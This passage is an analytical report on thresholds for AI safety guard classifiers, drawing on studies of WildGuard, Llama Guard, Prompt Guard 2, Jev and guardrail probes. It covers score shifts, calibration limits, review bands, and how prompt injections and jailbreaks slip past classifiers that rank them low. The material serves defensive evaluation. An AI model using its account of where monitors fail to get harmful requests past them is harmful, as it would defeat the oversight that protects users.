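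## What a threshold can and cannot recover

Lowering the threshold is the simplest response to missed harmful requests, because it needs no retraining or reviewers. It always risks more false alarms, and it catches more harm only if the missed requests score higher than enough of the benign ones.

In an invented day of traffic, a filter receives 99,000 benign requests and 1,000 harmful ones. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches 500 of the harmful requests and flags 990 benign ones. Of the remaining benign requests, 1,980 score between 0.1 and 0.5, 6,930 between 0.01 and 0.1, and 89,100 below 0.01. The table shows the effect of lower thresholds in two cases that differ only in the scores of the 500 missed harmful requests.

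| Threshold | Benign requests flagged | Harms caught if the misses score 0.1 to 0.5 | Harms caught if the misses score below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 990 (1%) | 500 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 2,970 (3%) | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 (10%) | 1,000 | 500 |

If the harmful inputs missed at a threshold of 0.5 score between 0.1 and 0.5, lowering the threshold to 0.1 catches all of them and adds about four false alarms per harm. If they score below 0.01, even a threshold of 0.01 catches none of them, and it flags a tenth of benign traffic. Recall at 0.5 is 50% in both cases, so verdicts at that threshold don't show which case applies.

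Misses that score between 0.1 and 0.5 are a score shift, since they still rank above 97% of benign requests. Misses below 0.01 are a ranking loss if they are spread evenly among the 89,100 benign requests in that range. To catch half of them, the operator would have to flag 54,450 benign requests, or 55% of all benign requests. But if the misses all scored just under 0.01 and nearly all of those benign requests scored much lower, a threshold slightly below 0.01 would catch them with about 10% false alarms. The boundary between a score shift and a ranking loss therefore depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept.

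A confident miss is not necessarily a ranking loss, because ordinary benign requests may score even lower.

Lowering the threshold also adds more false alarms per harmful request caught when harmful requests are rarer. If only 10 of the 100,000 requests were harmful and 5 of those scored between 0.1 and 0.5, catching them would add about 2,000 false alarms, or 400 for each harmful request caught.

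### How high the missed requests rank

AUROC combines the harms that a filter catches with those it misses. If a study also reports recall and the false-positive rate at the same threshold, one can separate the two:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = r\,A_{\text{caught}} + (1-r)\,A_{\text{missed}}$$

Here *r* is recall, and each *A* is the average share of benign inputs that score below a harmful input of that kind. A caught input scores above the threshold, so *A*<sub>caught</sub> is at least 1 minus the false-positive rate *f*. This gives a range for the misses:

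$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}-r}{1-r} \;\le\; A_{\text{missed}} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}-r(1-f)}{1-r}$$

In the invented example, *A*<sub>missed</sub> is at least 0.97 and AUROC is at least 0.98 for the score shift. For the ranking loss, *A*<sub>missed</sub> is about 0.45 and AUROC is about 0.72.

Karne's results on indirectly worded requests include an example close to each case. If his AUROC values and thresholds come from the same benign prompts, the indirect requests that WildGuard missed scored higher, on average, than 91% to 92% of those prompts, while those that Llama Guard 3 missed scored higher than only about 65%. A lower threshold would therefore help WildGuard much more than Llama Guard 3.

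The average can hide differences between misses. A value of 0.9 could mean that every miss outranks 90% of benign inputs, or that 90% of misses outrank every benign input and the other 10% outrank none.

### Why one temperature cannot help

Temperature scaling makes confident misses look less confident but keeps all inputs in the same order. The effect on a threshold is easiest to follow in odds, which are *s*/(1 − *s*) for an unsafe score *s*. A temperature *T* raises the odds to the power 1/*T*:

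$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/T}$$

A threshold *t′* on the new scores therefore flags the same inputs as a threshold *t* on the old scores, where the odds of *t* equal the odds of *t′* raised to the power *T*.

Suppose *T* is 2 and the operator sets a threshold of 0.1 on the rescaled scores. A score of 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9, and squaring them gives 1 to 81, so the equivalent threshold on the original scores is 1/82, or about 0.012. The operator could have used that threshold without rescaling. A missed request that scored 0.005 now scores 0.066 and looks less certain, but every benign request that scored 0.005 now scores 0.066 too.

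Temperature scaling reduced the measured ECE of several guards in Liu and colleagues' audit without changing any verdicts. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) give a larger example in *From Detection to Decision*, using the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2, a prompt-injection classifier. They chose the temperature on 2,000 separate labelled examples. On the test set, the average score of the missed attacks rose from 0.011 to 0.287 and ECE fell from 82% to 57%, but the classifier missed 39,119 of 41,981 attacks both before and after scaling.

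Contextual calibration, the correction based on blank inputs, has the same limit. With two labels, it multiplies all the odds by one constant. This can change verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, but some threshold on the uncorrected scores would give the same verdicts.

Even correct calibration would not reveal the misses in the ranking-loss case. Of the requests scoring below 0.01, 500 are harmful and 89,100 are benign, so about 0.56% are harmful. A filter that scored them all at 0.0056 would be perfectly calibrated in that range and would still let through half the day's harmful requests.

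The operator needs information beyond the guard score to catch these misses without flagging benign requests that have similar scores. MOOD's detectors add a measure of unfamiliarity, which can rank a harmful request above a familiar benign one with the same guard score. Using a higher temperature only for unfamiliar inputs could do this too, because it would raise their low scores towards 0.5 and leave the scores of familiar requests unchanged. Either method also raises the scores of harmless unfamiliar text, as the Swahili test showed.

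### Reviewing the middle scores

Some filters use two thresholds. They pass requests below the lower one, block those above the upper one and send the rest to a person or a slower model. On the invented traffic, an operator might review everything from 0.1 to 0.5. In the score-shift case, reviewers would read 2,480 requests and could find all 500 harmful requests that had been missed. In the ranking-loss case, they would read 1,980 requests, all benign. Extending the review range down to 0.01 would raise that to 8,910 requests, all still benign.

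The number of harmful requests below the lower threshold is therefore the minimum number that get through, however good the reviewers are. Raising the upper threshold doesn't reduce these misses, though it lets reviewers correct some false alarms.

Human review caught most errors on the ordinary benchmarks that Hu tested, but in Lan and colleagues' experiment on prompt injections, GPT-5.5 had to review nearly all inputs, starting with those that the first classifier was least sure about. To reduce the share of attacks missed to 1%, it had to review 91.9% of inputs when the first classifier was Prompt Guard 2 and 92.6% when it was the commercial classifier Jev. The system then blocked between 41% and 46% of benign inputs, partly because the team had set the reviewer's threshold to miss as few attacks as possible.

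Part of that workload comes from the test set, in which 88% of inputs are attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard 2 missed so many attacks that even with a perfect choice of inputs, a perfect reviewer would have had to review 81% of the total. For Jev, this minimum was 56%, but the review it needed covered 92.6%. A perfect reviewer choosing inputs at random would have had to review about 98%, so low confidence gave little help in finding the last of Jev's misses.

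### Jev as a filter for plain requests

Jev is a model from TypeSafe AI, a company that former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida founded with two colleagues. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) says that the model takes in unstructured information and returns "typed probabilistic decisions" instead of text. *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026) lists three kinds of answer: a choice among options, a score, and the probability that a statement is true. TypeSafe trained Jev with a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the developer decides how to act on each answer, and that Jev can still misclassify inputs or fail under attack.

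A developer can use Jev as a guard by asking it whether a request is harmful, although it is not a dedicated guard. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, placed it in front of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used 970 prompts: 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, and the 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts of XSTest.

The two-threshold filter passed prompts that scored below 0.3 and blocked those that scored 0.9 or higher. For prompts in between, the language model wrote an answer, and Jev judged that answer without access to the prompt. In the table, an answer counts as harmful-prompt output if it reached the user and contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases.

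| Filter | Harmful prompts answered, of 720 | Safe prompts refused, of 250 | Answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 527 | 3 | 0 |
| Block from 0.5 | 17 | 27 | 0 |
| Block from 0.9, review from 0.3 | 40 | 10 | 79 |
| Block from 0.765 | 33 | 10 | 0 |

The review band refused fewer safe prompts than a single threshold of 0.5 but let more harmful ones through. A single threshold of 0.765 refused as many safe prompts as the review band, let fewer harmful ones through, and required no review.

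According to the published counts, most of the 40 harmful prompts answered in this experiment got through because the reviewer, Jev, judged the answer acceptable. This happened with 29 prompts, all in the review band. The other 11 scored below 0.3, so their answers went out unreviewed. Jev blocked only 7 of the 36 answers to harmful prompts in the band, and 6 of the 43 answers to safe ones. Some of the answers that got through may have been harmless, since a hand check of 40 answers that the unfiltered model gave to harmful prompts found 6 safe ones.

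Other thresholds made the review band slightly better than a single threshold, but Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose and tested them on the same 970 prompts. They also chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, allowing at most 10% of safe ones to be refused, and tested them on the rest. The best two-threshold filter sent no prompts to review, and both kinds of filter refused 14% of the safe test prompts. The test set had only about 100 safe prompts, so some of the excess over 10% may be chance.

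The scores show at most a mild shift. The average score was 0.98 on AdvBench, 0.87 on XSTest's unsafe prompts and 0.14 on its safe ones. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.997, although a high value is easier to reach when 74% of prompts are harmful.

At a threshold of 0.5, Jev missed 22 of the 720 harmful prompts, though the language model refused a few of them. A threshold of 0.3 would have caught 6 to 11 of those 22 but flagged 20 to 23 more safe prompts. Ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms than XSTest's safe prompts, which sound harmful.

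XSTest's unsafe prompts are plain questions, and AdvBench consists of direct harmful instructions without the adversarial text that attacks add. Because none of these prompts was a jailbreak, the study provides little evidence about disguised requests, which Jev often missed in Mishra and colleagues' test.

### Jev-style models and prompt injections

Other companies soon released open models that answer the same kinds of question. Delaunay (2026) tested five of these, but not Jev, in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* One test has 250 prompts, half of them prompt injections, which try to override an AI system's instructions. The injections come from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write text to extract a secret from a defended AI or take control of it. The benign half contains 75 ordinary questions and 50 legitimate technical questions containing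 words such as "password" or "override".

The table adds two classifiers from Lan and colleagues' much larger test. The last column applies the formula for *A*<sub>missed</sub> to the published figures.

| Model | Test | Recall at 0.5 (%) | Benign flagged at 0.5 (%) | AUROC | Benign prompts outranked by the average miss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1 0.8B | Delaunay | 9.6 | 0.8 | 0.933 | 93 |
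| Nimble 9B | Delaunay | 69.6 | 0.0 | 0.988 | 96 |
| Tev1 4B | Delaunay | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.996 | 99 |
| Clef-Flash 9B | Delaunay | 80.0 | 0.0 | 0.996 | 98 |
| Clef 27B | Delaunay | 95.2 | 0.0 | 0.998 | 96 |
| Jev | Lan and colleagues | 35.1 | 4.8 | 0.871 | 80 to 83 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Lan and colleagues | 6.8 | 10.0 | 0.757 | 74 to 75 |

All five of Delaunay's models show a score shift. The smallest caught only 12 of the 125 attacks at a threshold of 0.5, but the average attack it missed still scored above 93% of the benign prompts, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. Delaunay does not publish the scores, so the right threshold is unknown, and 125 benign prompts are too few to precisely set a threshold for a 1% false alarm rate.

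The smallest model's Brier score also limits how confident its misses could have been. Delaunay's version adds the squared errors of both options, so the published 0.535 is twice the usual score. If that score was computed from the same answers as the recall, at most 69 of the 113 misses had a confidence above 0.9, and the average attack score across the misses was at least 0.23. A moderately lower threshold might therefore have caught many of them.

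The players wrote these attacks against the chat models in the game, and nobody adapted them to the five classifiers. The attacks also target an application's instructions, so a classifier that does well on them may not do well on requests for dangerous information.

Lan and colleagues tested Jev on 47,611 inputs, including obfuscated attacks and attacks hidden in outside documents. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its recall was only 12.5%. Its misses scored 0.163 on average, so they were not very confident errors, but about a fifth of benign inputs scored higher. For an operator who can accept only 1% false alarms, this result is much closer to a ranking loss than Delaunay's results are.

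The mix of sources may distort this comparison. BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in documents, supplied 86% of the attacks, while 97% of the benign inputs came from another benchmark, PIDS-Bench. A difference in score between the two groups may therefore be partly due to the kind of document, not the attack. The team warns against treating the pooled figures as a general ranking of models.

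Operators of the open models also need to check which number their threshold applies to. When the model chooses among options, it returns a "confidence" value as well as the probabilities. Delaunay found that in the four smaller models this value is an entropy-based measure of how concentrated the probabilities are. With two options, a confidence of 0.85 corresponds to a probability of about 0.98 for the chosen one, so a cut-off of 0.85 on confidence is much stricter than the same cut-off on probability.

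### When the model changes instead of the requests

A threshold can also fail when the requests stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied linear probes that read a language model's activations. They trained each probe, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then replaced the language model with a later version while keeping the probe, threshold and test prompts the same.

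The 18 comparisons cover 16 updates. The first nine are mostly updates from a base model to its chat version, and the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine are mostly updates between chat versions, and the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also used different data and prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. The table shows four of the comparisons.

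| Model update | Test data | False-alarm rate multiplied by | Recall before (%) | Recall after, same threshold (%) | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 39.6 | 79.1 | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71.3 | 89.4 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, base | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
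| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 73.8 | 36.5 | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multipliers are averages over repeated splits of the benign prompts, so they differ slightly from the ratio of these two rates.) Recall also doubled, but only because most scores had moved up relative to the fixed threshold; the probe was no better at recognising harm. In the last row, most scores moved down, and the probe lost half its recall. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 comparisons, so checking only the ranking would have missed these failures.

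A small shift in scores can cause a large change in false alarms. If benign scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean and flags about 15% of benign inputs. The ranking of inputs does not change, because harmful scores rise by the same amount. In the real updates, the spread of the scores often changed too. Shire and Kim's model accounting for both changes predicted the false-alarm multiplier to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases, compared with 73% for a model of the shift alone.

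Scoring 1,000 stored benign prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold at the top 1% of scores required no new labels. In all nine comparisons of the first group, this returned the false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

Recall after the reset ranged from 35.1% to 72.1%. For the Mistral update, it was 35.1% on Aegis 2.0 and 62.6% on WildGuardMix. The reset thus removed the apparent gain and left recall 4.5 and 8.7 points lower than before the update. In the other seven comparisons, recall stayed about the same or rose. The Mistral losses show that a nearly constant AUROC does not guarantee the same recall at 1% false alarms, which depends only on the highest-scoring benign prompts. Shire and Kim report resets only for the first group, so they do not show how much a reset would help after the update that halved recall.

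Resetting the threshold works after the update because the update shifts benign scores as well as harmful ones, so benign prompts alone are enough to show that the threshold is in the wrong place. A jailbreak lowers the score of a harmful request but leaves the scores of ordinary benign prompts unchanged. Resetting the threshold on those prompts would give the same threshold, and the jailbreak would still get past the classifier.

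Stored benign prompts are also a good test of whether a model update has damaged the threshold. Shire and Kim checked 156 combinations of model update, dataset and layer in the first group. They compared how many stored prompts the probe flagged before and after each update. This comparison identified 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and wrongly reported such a change in 11% of the others. A check based on AUROC identified 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.
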